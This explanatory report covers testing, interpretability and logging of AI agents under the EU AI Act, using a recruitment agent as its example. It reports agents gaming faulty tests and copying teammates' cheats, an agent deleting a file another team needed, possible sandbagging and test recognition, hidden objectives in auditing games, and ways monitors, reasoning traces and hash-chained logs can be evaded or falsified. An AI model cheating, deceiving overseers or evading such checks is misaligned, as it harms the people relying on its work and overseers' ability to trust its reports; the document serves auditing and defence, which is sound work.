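Companies increasingly run agents in teams whose members read each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether an agent that behaves well alone still does so in a team. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each session in which a model submitted work as one agent.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. Its instructions were not to tailor its code to the tests, and to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example with code that returned the wrong answer the test required.

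When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw a cheat in the record that the system had labelled as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Testing agents only on their own would have missed nearly all of this cheating.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still copied it. Vaid suggests that agents infer from the label that the group permits the cheat, or that they learn from the code how to do it, and both explanations may be right.

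Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Agents saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12%. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the cheating did not always persist.

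Some of the effect did not need a team. When Vaid added a sentence to lone agents' instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents in a team with an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the record instead of running a live team. An evaluator can therefore study much of this behaviour with less effort by showing a single agent a teammate's bad work, although it is difficult to know which bad work to plant.

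The results may not carry over to other kinds of work or other models. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and about four fifths of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The scoring software also made mistakes. In the first experiment, more than a fifth of the submissions it flagged as cheats were not cheats, and Vaid later improved it.

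For the recruitment firm, the risk would come from any notes its agents share. Suppose one agent marks a degree as confirmed without contacting the university, and the software accepts the entry. Other agents that read it might start doing the same, even though each had passed the firm's tests when tested alone. The firm could check for this by putting such an entry in the notes and watching what the next agent does.

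### What tests do establish

Despite these problems, tests can reveal dangerous abilities. They are far better at this than at ruling such abilities out, because a single success proves that a model has a skill, while a failure proves much less. AISI's evaluation of OpenAI's models used a simulated company network in which nobody had planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests and GPT-5.6 Sol completed none. By the same arithmetic as before, 12 successes in 12 independent attempts imply a success rate of at least 78% in those conditions. A regulator could conclude from these results, without thousands more runs, that the newer model is much better at breaking into networks.

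Tests also separate models by how they behave. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, with 17 benchmarks whose questions it keeps private so that developers can't train on them. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

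| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The table combines Gray Swan's figure for Gemini 4 Neon with the rates in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too wide to be noise, and a firm choosing a model for its agent should take it into account. Small differences mean less, because 25 scenarios are a small sample of the situations an agent can meet. The models at the top may also rank there partly because they are better at recognising tests.

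Both studies tested Claude Opus 5.5. Vaid found no cheating in 84 cases, which by the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3.6% on the cheating rate. Gray Swan found cheating in 4.1% of runs. The two results are compatible because Vaid's bound applies only to programming problems like those Vaid used. But an auditor who had taken it as a bound on the model's dishonesty in general would have been wrong.

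Regulators in other fields also infer from samples. If 3,000 patients take a new medicine and none suffers liver damage, the true rate could still be one in 1,000. Regulators approve medicines on this kind of evidence and then monitor them in use, because rarer side effects often show up only after approval. The AI Act similarly combines tests before release with monitoring afterwards.

The comparison with drug trials is limited because a liver reacts to a drug in the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial, while a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The Volkswagen scandal of 2015 is a closer precedent. Software in the company's diesel cars recognised laboratory tests and cut emissions only during them, and the EU responded by adding tests on the road. Engineers had written the code that recognised the tests, and investigators could eventually find it. A language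 model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it. Test results can also become outdated if the developer updates the model, whereas a medicine's formula stays the same.

### How much testing to demand

More tests give more confidence but cost more, and EU law limits what a regulator can require. Under the principle of proportionality, a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply this principle to tests of general-purpose models. Several of them work at the European Commission's AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity.

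Mougan and colleagues consider an evaluation suitable if it is realistic, sensitive enough to detect changes in ability, specific to the risk, and rigorous. An evaluation is necessary if any less burdensome one would be less informative. It is balanced if the burden is not clearly out of proportion to what the regulator learns, given how dangerous the model might be and how large the company is. The researchers admit that nobody yet has a good method for measuring how informative an evaluation is or for weighing that against the burden.

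They suggest testing in tiers. Their example is a criminal who uses a model to find unknown flaws in open-source software. The cheapest of three existing tests, HonestCyberEval, gives the model the piece of code that contains the flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in reality, so the evaluator can stop there. If the model passes, the evaluator moves on to BountyBench, which is closer to how security experts work, and then perhaps to CyberGym, which has a larger and more varied set of flaws but seems to cost the most to run.

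This is a sensible way to spare smaller developers, but it has a weakness for frontier models. If a model fails an early test by sandbagging, the evaluator will wrongly stop after only the least thorough testing. A regulator could reduce the risk by accepting an early failure only if the model also performs as expected on related tasks that don't look dangerous. In practice, many frontier models will pass the cheap tests anyway, and their developers will have to pay for the expensive ones.

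The recruitment firm faces the same trade-off on a smaller scale. If one run costs five cents, testing 3,000 pairs of CVs at two runs per pair costs €300, and no authority should accept that this is too much for a company selling a hiring tool. Testing three million pairs would cost €300,000, which a small firm would struggle to justify. That money would probably be better spent on checking how the agent ranks real applicants after release, when there is no test for it to recognise.

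## Looking inside the model through explanations, activations and written reasoning

Tests can show that the recruitment agent marks down applicants with career breaks, but not why. The rules on explanation assume that someone can find the reason, or at least approximate it well enough for an employer to judge a ranking and a rejected applicant to challenge it.

### What the law asks someone to explain

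Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act protect the people who use a system by requiring output that the employer can interpret and an overseer who understands the agent's limits. Buscemi and colleagues list seven ways to verify the oversight duty, such as confirming that a person can take control at any time. All seven check procedures or product features, and none tests whether an overseer understands a ranking correctly.

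Article 86 gives the applicant a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a deployer bases the decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer has to provide the explanations, not the recruitment firm or the model developer. Like the Act's other high-risk rules, this right will have little practical effect on hiring before December 2027.

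None of these articles plainly requires a causal account of what happened inside the network. The "main elements of the decision" could mean only the employer's criteria and the applicant's score on each.

Article 13 of the Act covers the information given to deployers, and it requires a capability to explain outputs only "where applicable". In *TRACE*, Pathak (2026) goes further than the text by reading it as requiring high-risk systems to explain any individual decision on demand, to a regulator or to the person affected.

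A very weak reading also has problems, because an explanation unrelated to the real decision would not help anyone contest it. The EU's Court of Justice took a middle position in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a customer who was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. The court was interpreting data protection law, which has its own right to information about automated decisions. It held that a company must explain, in terms the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data, and that handing over a complex formula does not satisfy this right. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. The ruling does not settle what Article 86 means, but under its reasoning neither a copy of the model's weights nor a generic paragraph about "our algorithm" would seem adequate.

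### Explanations made after the decision

Feature attribution divides the credit or blame for an output among the inputs. SHAP, a widely used method, does this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players according to what each one adds. The software hides all the inputs, reveals them one at a time, and records how much each one changes the output. An input's Shapley value is its average effect over every possible order of revealing the inputs.

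Suppose the agent scores an applicant out of 100 on just two inputs.

| What the model sees | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither input | 50 |
| Ten years' experience only | 70 |
| Career break only | 44 |
| Both | 52 |

Experience adds 20 points if the software reveals it first and 8 if it reveals it second, so its Shapley value is the average, 14. The career break takes off 6 points if revealed first and 18 if revealed second, so its value is −12. The two values add up to 2, the difference between 50 and 52. But an applicant who reads that the break lowered their score by 12 points would be misled, because someone with the same experience and no break would have scored 18 points more.

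A real CV makes this much harder. With 30 inputs there are over a billion combinations to score, so the software has to sample them. It also has to put something in place of each hidden input, and a CV with half its lines missing is unlike what the agent normally reads.

Another method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the input, fits a simple formula to the model's scores for them, and reports the formula's weights as the explanation. The alterations are random, so two runs can give the same applicant different reasons. Pathak considers this flaw inherent in the method. Pathak also cites research in which biased models were built so that SHAP gave harmless-looking explanations of their decisions.

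In Pathak's case study, a bank-style fraud detector checked 50,000 transactions a day with 98.46% accuracy. On the day auditors arrived, the explanations for 23% of its decisions fell below the required quality threshold. For transactions above $10,000, the figure was 62%. The study covers one system and has one author, but it shows that a good average can hide poor explanations for the decisions that matter most.

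Pathak's quality score combines how much of a prediction the explanation covers, whether SHAP and LIME agree, and whether similar cases get similar explanations. An explanation could score well on all three and still be wrong, for instance if both methods miss the same factor.

The firm could also ask the agent why it gave a score. This is easy, but the answer is only more output from the same model.

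### Reading activations

An auditor can train a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. To find out whether the model infers applicants' sex, the auditor could collect 1,000 CVs with the names removed, record the model's activations for each, and train the probe on most of them to predict whether a man or a woman wrote the CV.

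If the probe predicts sex well on CVs it has not seen, the activations contain that information, but the agent may not use it in scoring. To find out, the auditor would have to change the activations that carry the information, run the rest of the calculation and see whether the score changes. A probe also detects only what someone trained it to detect, so a probe for sex won't detect age, and one that researchers have trained to detect lies won't detect sex or age.

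Sparse autoencoders can find patterns in a model's activations without being told what to look for. An autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each set of activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of patterns, called features. People or language models then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. For example, features labelled "gaps in employment" and "formal tone" might be active when the agent reads a certain CV. The rebuilt activations are never perfect copies, so the list of active features can leave out something that affected the agent's score for the CV. A label can also be wrong for texts that the labeller didn't read.

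Even correct labels would not make the model's calculation easy to follow. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study connections that look important in the weights but are irrelevant or harmful to what the model does. Two readable features can be strongly connected even though they are never active together. An auditor who inferred the calculation from the weights alone could therefore report a link between career breaks and low scores that never affects a real applicant.

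### The argument over individual neurons

Researchers turned to autoencoders because individual neurons, the units that produce many of a model's activations, seemed impossible to interpret. In an early image model, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded from such cases that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped find some of the original examples. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the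 open model Qwen3-32B have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on what counts as "one thing" and on how many weak activations are included.

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, in which AI agents wrote a short description of what each neuron does in another Qwen model. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also switched neurons off and replaced their strong activations with values simulated from the descriptions, which recovered 73% of the repairable damage. In another November paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic's Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output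 at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Shone and Dunlap also give an example of how descriptions go wrong. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a major change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. That figure doesn't necessarily contradict Cammarata's 90%, because researchers could know what most of a model's parts do and still understand little about how they work together.

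The number of parts is also a problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep the increase in prediction error to 2.9% or less. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed about 14,000 and the largest about 286,000. For a CV of 1,000 tokens, the largest model would need about 286 million neuron activations. AI agents could read them all, but then an auditor would have to check the agents' summary.

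All these results come from open models. As testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the techniques work on the labs' unpublished architectures.

The 2026 findings make it more plausible that auditors will one day interpret a model's parts without first training an autoencoder, but auditors cannot yet use them to explain why a model gave an applicant a particular rank. Meanwhile, the largest research teams have scaled back their aim of explaining models completely. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to understand models fully and towards safety work that could prove useful within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

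### Searching for something that researchers have hidden

The best evidence on whether these methods help an auditor comes from auditing games. In these games, researchers train a model to have a hidden objective or habit, and people or AI agents try to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it predicted the automated graders in its training would reward, including catering to irrational preferences the graders supposedly had. Four teams had up to three days to investigate the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, using methods that included autoencoders, prompting and searches of the data. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model, did not find the objective.

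This result was encouraging, but the sample was small, with only one model and four teams. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *AuditBench*, with an AI agent as the auditor. They built 56 versions of an open Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. The auditing agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could write 25,000 tokens while investigating. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any guess was right. They ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

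| Tools the auditing agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus messages the model writes as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus forced openings to the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus changes to activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools each relied on a helper model that wrote a wide range of prompts for the agent, and none of them used activations. Without the helper model, the same tools did no better than chat. Tools that use activations helped somewhat on the easiest group of models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Autoencoders gave little benefit on any group.

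Access to a model's internals can still be useful. The auditing agent was a small model that is now more than a year old, and it often wasted good evidence. It used some tools too little, mistook noise for a signal, or saw the right clue and drew no conclusion from it. Shone and Dunlap had more success with neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). They compared fine-tuned models with the versions from before the fine-tuning, and the differences helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also tested methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and found that most seemed to hide it instead. An auditor could check a developer's claim to have removed a dangerous skill this way, provided the developer hands over both versions of the model.

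The results of a search also depend heavily on the tool. Using ordinary chat, Sheshadri and colleagues' agent detected a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. When it could also read transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool, it detected the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the deference in 41. An auditor who used only chat and found nothing would therefore have good grounds to rule out the concern for animal welfare, but not the deference.

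### Reading the chain of thought

Frontier models usually write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text is far easier to read than activations. A person or another model can search it for, say, a remark that a gap in a CV probably means the applicant has children. This works only if the model does its reasoning in the text and the text reflects what drives the answer.

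Researchers measure this in two ways, both of which appear in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026). Faithfulness means that the text accurately describes the model's internal computation. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers test whether the text helps predict the model's behaviour. A second model reads the answer and reasoning for one case and predicts the first model's answer to a slightly different case. If its accuracy rises from 60% without the reasoning to 75% with it, the reasoning contained useful information.

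Monitorability is how well a monitor that reads only the model's chain of thought can detect a particular influence on its answer. To test this, the researchers change something that alters the answer. The score is the share of influenced cases that the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of uninfluenced cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the uninfluenced cases.

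The newest models are becoming harder to read by these and similar measures. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) collects what developers reported up to October. OpenAI disclosed "a substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, which can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its reasoning is still legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its Mythos models, and Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words.

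Developers can also damage this evidence through training. If they penalise certain content in the chain of thought, a model may learn to leave that content out while behaving as before. A regulator that punished companies for suspicious-looking reasoning could therefore end up with reasoning that looks cleaner but is less informative.

Davies and Bearman propose that developers regularly disclose five things:

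- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning and relevant details of the architecture
- how easily a person can follow the reasoning
- how faithful it is
- how much harmful behaviour the monitoring system misses
- how much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone

They checked the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. No company reported all five, although at least one company reported each of them. Most of the figures came from the companies' own private tests, and outsiders can't reproduce them without the raw reasoning. Companies have real reasons to withhold it, since competitors could train models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information.

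Disclosure has not stopped the decline. OpenAI reported the drop for GPT-6 Astra, was heavily criticized for it, and still released the model. But without that report, a firm choosing a model for its agent would not have known that the model's written reasoning had become a less reliable guide.

### What auditors would still need

An auditor who relies on any of these methods has to know what it can miss. If an attribution report, a probe and the chain of thought all point to a lack of management experience, that may well be one reason for a low score, but none of them shows that it was the only reason. This matters in discrimination cases because an employer can have a legitimate reason and an unlawful one at the same time.

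Error rates are just as important. Suppose a probe catches 90% of the decisions in which the agent used an applicant's sex, and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If the agent used sex in 100 of 10,000 decisions, the probe would flag 90 of those and 495 of the other 9,900, so only about 15% of its 585 flags would be correct. The auditor also has to know the probe's error rates for this agent and these CVs, which requires cases where the right answer is already known. Auditing games supply such cases, but only for behaviours that researchers thought to plant. Every model in AuditBench also has a planted behaviour, so its success rates do not measure how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model.

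There is also no agreed standard for how good these results must be. Tigges and colleagues' 95% accuracy is impressive for research, but it comes from distinguishing texts that usually activate a neuron from random text. Distinguishing them from very similar texts is harder. Pathak's threshold came from the organisation's own governance process. An authority that received either figure in a technical file could not tell whether it was good enough.

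Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to model internals, but say the top two of their four assurance levels are not yet technically feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. For now, evidence from inside a model is most useful as a lead to test. If a probe suggests that the recruitment agent infers sex from hobbies, the auditor can alter the hobbies on 500 CVs and count how many applicants' results change.

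### What a rejected applicant could learn

If the applicant ranked 41st of 60 asks for an explanation, the employer can truthfully say that software scored the CV against the job requirements, what those requirements were, where the applicant ranked, and whether anyone looked at the ranking before the rejection went out. Good records are enough to support this answer, which covers the system's role in the decision.

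The employer could also report what happens when the CV changes. If the recruitment firm runs the original CV 20 times, the applicant might always rank between 38th and 44th, but between 21st and 27th without the gap in 2021. The employer can then say that the gap lowered the ranking by roughly 17 places. This accurately describes the agent's behaviour, the applicant can understand it, and an authority can repeat the test on the same version of the agent. It also fits what the Court of Justice suggested. But it doesn't show whether the model treated the gap as lost experience or as a sign of motherhood, and the difference might matter a lot to a court.

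The agent's own written reason needs more caution. It can sound plausible without being correct, so the employer should not give it to the applicant until it has been tested. Suppose the reason was "limited leadership experience". The firm can add two years as a team leader to the CV and run the agent again. If the ranking hardly changes, the stated reason probably wasn't what held the applicant back, and the employer should not pass it on. If the applicant rises ten places, leadership experience did matter, though perhaps alongside other factors the agent left out.

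Employers can't easily run these tests because the recruitment firm controls the agent. The firm could add a button that reruns a CV with chosen changes. At five cents a run, 40 runs would cost €2. Article 13 does not clearly require such a feature.

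## Recording and overseeing what an agent does

The recruitment firm can rerun a rejected applicant's CV only if someone kept the CV, the agent's instructions and the version numbers from the day of the ranking. The AI Act's logging rules rest on the assumption that such records will exist and that an investigator can trace each action to the person or company responsible. Keeping records and tracing actions are harder with agents because one request from a recruiter can set off hundreds of steps, some in other companies' software.

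### What a useful trace holds

A trace is the ordered record of one run. For each step, an investigator would want to know:

- the identity and version of the agent, and the version of the model
- the instruction the agent was following
- the context, meaning whatever the agent had retrieved and read
- what the software sent to the model, and the model's reply
- the tool the agent called, with the parameters (such as an email's recipient and text)
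- the result the tool returned
- the permission the agent used, and who granted it
- any human approval
- the time

Logs can easily omit an action's parameters, such as the recipient of an email. Zhao examined a September 2026 draft on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. The draft's seven minimum log fields include the action but not its parameters. A log with only these fields could show that the recruitment agent sent an email, but not whom it rejected.

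According to *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), compliance guidance stresses that software should write each entry in the record when the event happens, not reconstruct the record at the end of the run.

### A trace for the applicant ranked 41st

Suppose the employer told the agent to rank 60 applicants, invite 20 and reject 40. The table shows a shortened trace for the applicant ranked 41st. Article 12 does not list what a hiring tool's logs must contain, so the right-hand column is a judgement based on the article's stated purposes, such as identifying substantial modifications.

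| Time | Entry | Does Article 12 require it? |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Run starts: agent version 3.2, model version 5.1 | Arguable, with a strong case, since a new version may be a substantial modification |
| 09:14:02 | Instruction: rank 60, invite 20, reject 40 | Arguable |
| 09:14:05 | Tool call: open application 0417. Result: two-page CV | Arguable |
| 09:14:06 | Context: two notes from earlier runs | Arguable |
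| 09:14:07 | Tool call: ask another company's agent to confirm the degree. Result: "confirmed" | Arguable |
| 09:14:09 | Model's reply: score 52, "limited leadership experience" | Score: clearly. Reason: arguable |
| 09:20:30 | Final rank: 41 of 60 | Clearly |
| 09:31:08 | The account "recruiting" opens the ranking | Arguable |
| 09:31:40 | The same account approves all 40 rejections | Arguable |
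| 09:31:41 | Tool call: email a rejection to the applicant from the "recruiting" mailbox. Result: sent | Rejection: clearly. Mailbox used: arguable |
| No entry | How the other company's agent confirmed the degree | Missing from the trace |
| No entry | Which person was using the "recruiting" account | Missing from the trace |
| No entry | Whether leadership experience really lowered the score | Missing, and no log could supply it |

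A firm that logged only the score, the rank and the rejection might well comply with Article 12, but nobody could use its log to repeat the ranking or find out whether a recruiter had looked at the application.

### What the draft standards are known to cover

Two draft standards could narrow the "arguable" entries. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, provides the technical basis for logging, and that the European one, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and is intended to become a harmonised standard under the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the version of prEN 18229-1 that went out for comment in May. In late September, Zhao found that prEN 18229-1 was still awaiting approval and that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft.

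VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, describes earlier versions of the international and European drafts on logging. Under the international draft, a system writes log entries during routine operation, during automated monitoring and when people intervene. The entries record error codes, severity, retries, recovery steps, times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. The draft also covers storage and access, and includes a sample data structure. The European draft adds a requirement to use risk management to decide which events to log, and sets requirements for events that deployers need for monitoring.

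This would help an engineer find out why an email failed to send. It would help less with an unfair ranking, because the agent produces no error code when it marks a candidate down for a career break. The international draft does not set a fixed format, so two firms could follow it and keep quite different records. The recruitment firm would still largely choose what to log, although it would have to justify its choices through its risk analysis.

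The drafting process is hard for outsiders to follow. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how the standards bodies draft standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### How a hash chain reveals changes

A log is weak evidence if its owner can edit it unnoticed. The usual protection is a hash chain. A hash function, *H*, turns any text into a short string of characters called a hash. The same text always produces the same hash, a tiny change produces a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to find two texts that share a hash. For each new entry, *e(i)*, the software calculates a hash from the entry and the previous hash:

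*h(i)* = *H*(*h(i−1)*, *e(i)*)

The system in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the standard hash function SHA-256 and starts the chain with the fixed word "GENESIS", since the first entry has no predecessor. A checking program recalculates every hash in order and reports the first mismatch.

Suppose the employer edits the ninth entry in the trace to hide that someone approved 40 rejections at once. The entry no longer matches its stored hash, *h(9)*. If the employer replaces *h(9)*, the tenth entry fails the check, because the software calculated *h(10)* from the old value. The employer would have to recalculate every later hash.

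Someone with full control of the log can do that. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, also points out that anyone can cut entries off the end, because the beginning of a valid chain is a valid chain too. An auditor can detect both kinds of tampering if an outsider holds a recent hash and the number of entries at that point. The recruitment firm could send these to its customers every hour. It could still rewrite the past hour's entries before sending the next hash, so a shorter interval gives better protection.

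### Intact records can be incomplete or false

A hash chain protects only what the software wrote into it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Records can also be lost by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* measured silent losses of 9.66% of records when two processes wrote to a log at once, and 31.32% when eight did.

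In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent's harness falsifies its log. A harness is the program that runs the agent's loop, calls its tools and usually writes its log. They added a hash chain to a harness called aider and made it falsify its own log in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain passed the check in all 28 runs because the harness falsified each entry before hashing it.

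The researchers also found gaps in agents' logs. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects a reply in which the model makes several tool calls at once, then logs neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs with the unmodified program, 19 logs looked complete but lacked tool calls that the model had made. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

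Their remedy is a second record, kept by a program separate from the harness. This program logs everything that passes between the harness and the model, every process the agent starts, and every file it changes. Software compares the two records. An entry found only in the second record was omitted from the harness's log, and an entry found only in the harness's log was invented or altered.

| Test | Altered records detected | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
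|---|---|---|
| New records in five formats | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| New records, with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The single false alarm in the first row makes the software look more accurate than it is, because the researchers wrote some of the exceptions after reading those records. With only the exceptions they had planned, it raised 37 false alarms. The second row is a better guide to its accuracy. The researchers also asked a model that knew the rules to add false entries that the comparison would miss. The comparison missed all 35 entries that reused a genuine sentence. After a one-line fix, none of 50 new attempts succeeded.

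All of these tests used programming tasks of at most seven minutes, but the principle should also apply to the recruitment agent because its most important action passes through a mail server. If the employer runs that server, its delivery log can serve as the second record, which the firm that sells the agent cannot edit.

### Claims that records can settle

Suppose the firm tells customers that "a recruiter approves every rejection". Zhao argues that nobody can check such a claim until it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The firm could instead claim that, for every rejection the agent emailed in March, a signed-in recruiter had approved its recipient and text beforehand, as shown by the logs of the approval server and the mail server.

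An auditor can then reach one of three verdicts. If the mail server shows that the agent sent a rejection, and a complete approval log has no approval for it, the records contradict the claim. If independent records cover every rejection and each has an approval, the records support it. Otherwise the auditor can't decide, and should report which record was missing.

Zhao proves that the agent's own log is never enough to support such a claim. The agent might send two rejections in March, both with approval. Or it might also send a third without approval and leave it out of its log. The log would be identical in both cases, and so would its hashes and signatures. An auditor who reads only the log would have to give the same verdict in both cases, and "supported" would be wrong in the second.

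This asymmetry is useful to regulators because one unapproved email contradicts the claim, whereas supporting it takes records of every email. Zhao's worked example uses invented records, and the method as a whole has not been tested in practice, but Dai and colleagues' results suggest that comparing two records works.

### Whose authority the agent used

In the sample trace, the agent and the recruiters share the "recruiting" account. The log can show what the account did but not who was using it, so the employer could blame the agent for a recruiter's email, or a recruiter for the agent's.

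*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) traces authority through five layers: the user, the organisation that runs the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents and the tools. Each layer should pass on no more authority than it received. Agents can break this rule without hacking anything. For example, a junior recruiter who isn't allowed to see salary records can get them by asking an agent whose own account can open them. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem.

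Surapani and colleagues want software to check permission at every tool call, instead of relying on a broad permission granted at the start of the run. They reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments in which people can reliably trace each important action to a person, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. One largely unsolved problem is that an agent may have permission for each of 500 small actions that together do something nobody would have approved, such as copying the whole applicant database.

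Several proposals would make authority easier to trace. Nannini and colleagues suggest giving an agent credentials only for the action it is about to take. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that keeps keys and rules on a separate machine, out of the agent's reach, and logs every decision to allow or refuse a tool call. In the IETF draft, an authorisation server issues and records permissions. The draft states that confirmations in an agent's own interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization", so a click on "approve" in the recruitment agent's window would need a matching permission on the server.

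None of this gives the employer another company's records. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 30 experts, warns that a supervisor may see only the final output while another organisation controls the logs that explain it. In the sample trace, the employer sees the word "confirmed" but can't tell whether anyone contacted the university. The recruitment firm could attach an identifier to each request and contractually require its supplier to keep the matching record and hand it over when asked. That would work for a supplier the firm has chosen, but it would be much harder to arrange if the agent found the service itself during a run or if the supplier passed the task on to another company.

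### Traceability against data protection

A trace complete enough to rerun a ranking contains the applicant's CV, and perhaps emails and notes about health or family. Jenkins and colleagues call this a paradox, because the records that make an agent accountable can become a form of surveillance. A second, independent log adds to the problem by creating another copy. In Dai and colleagues' tests, the independent log had to be at least slightly larger than the logs it checked.

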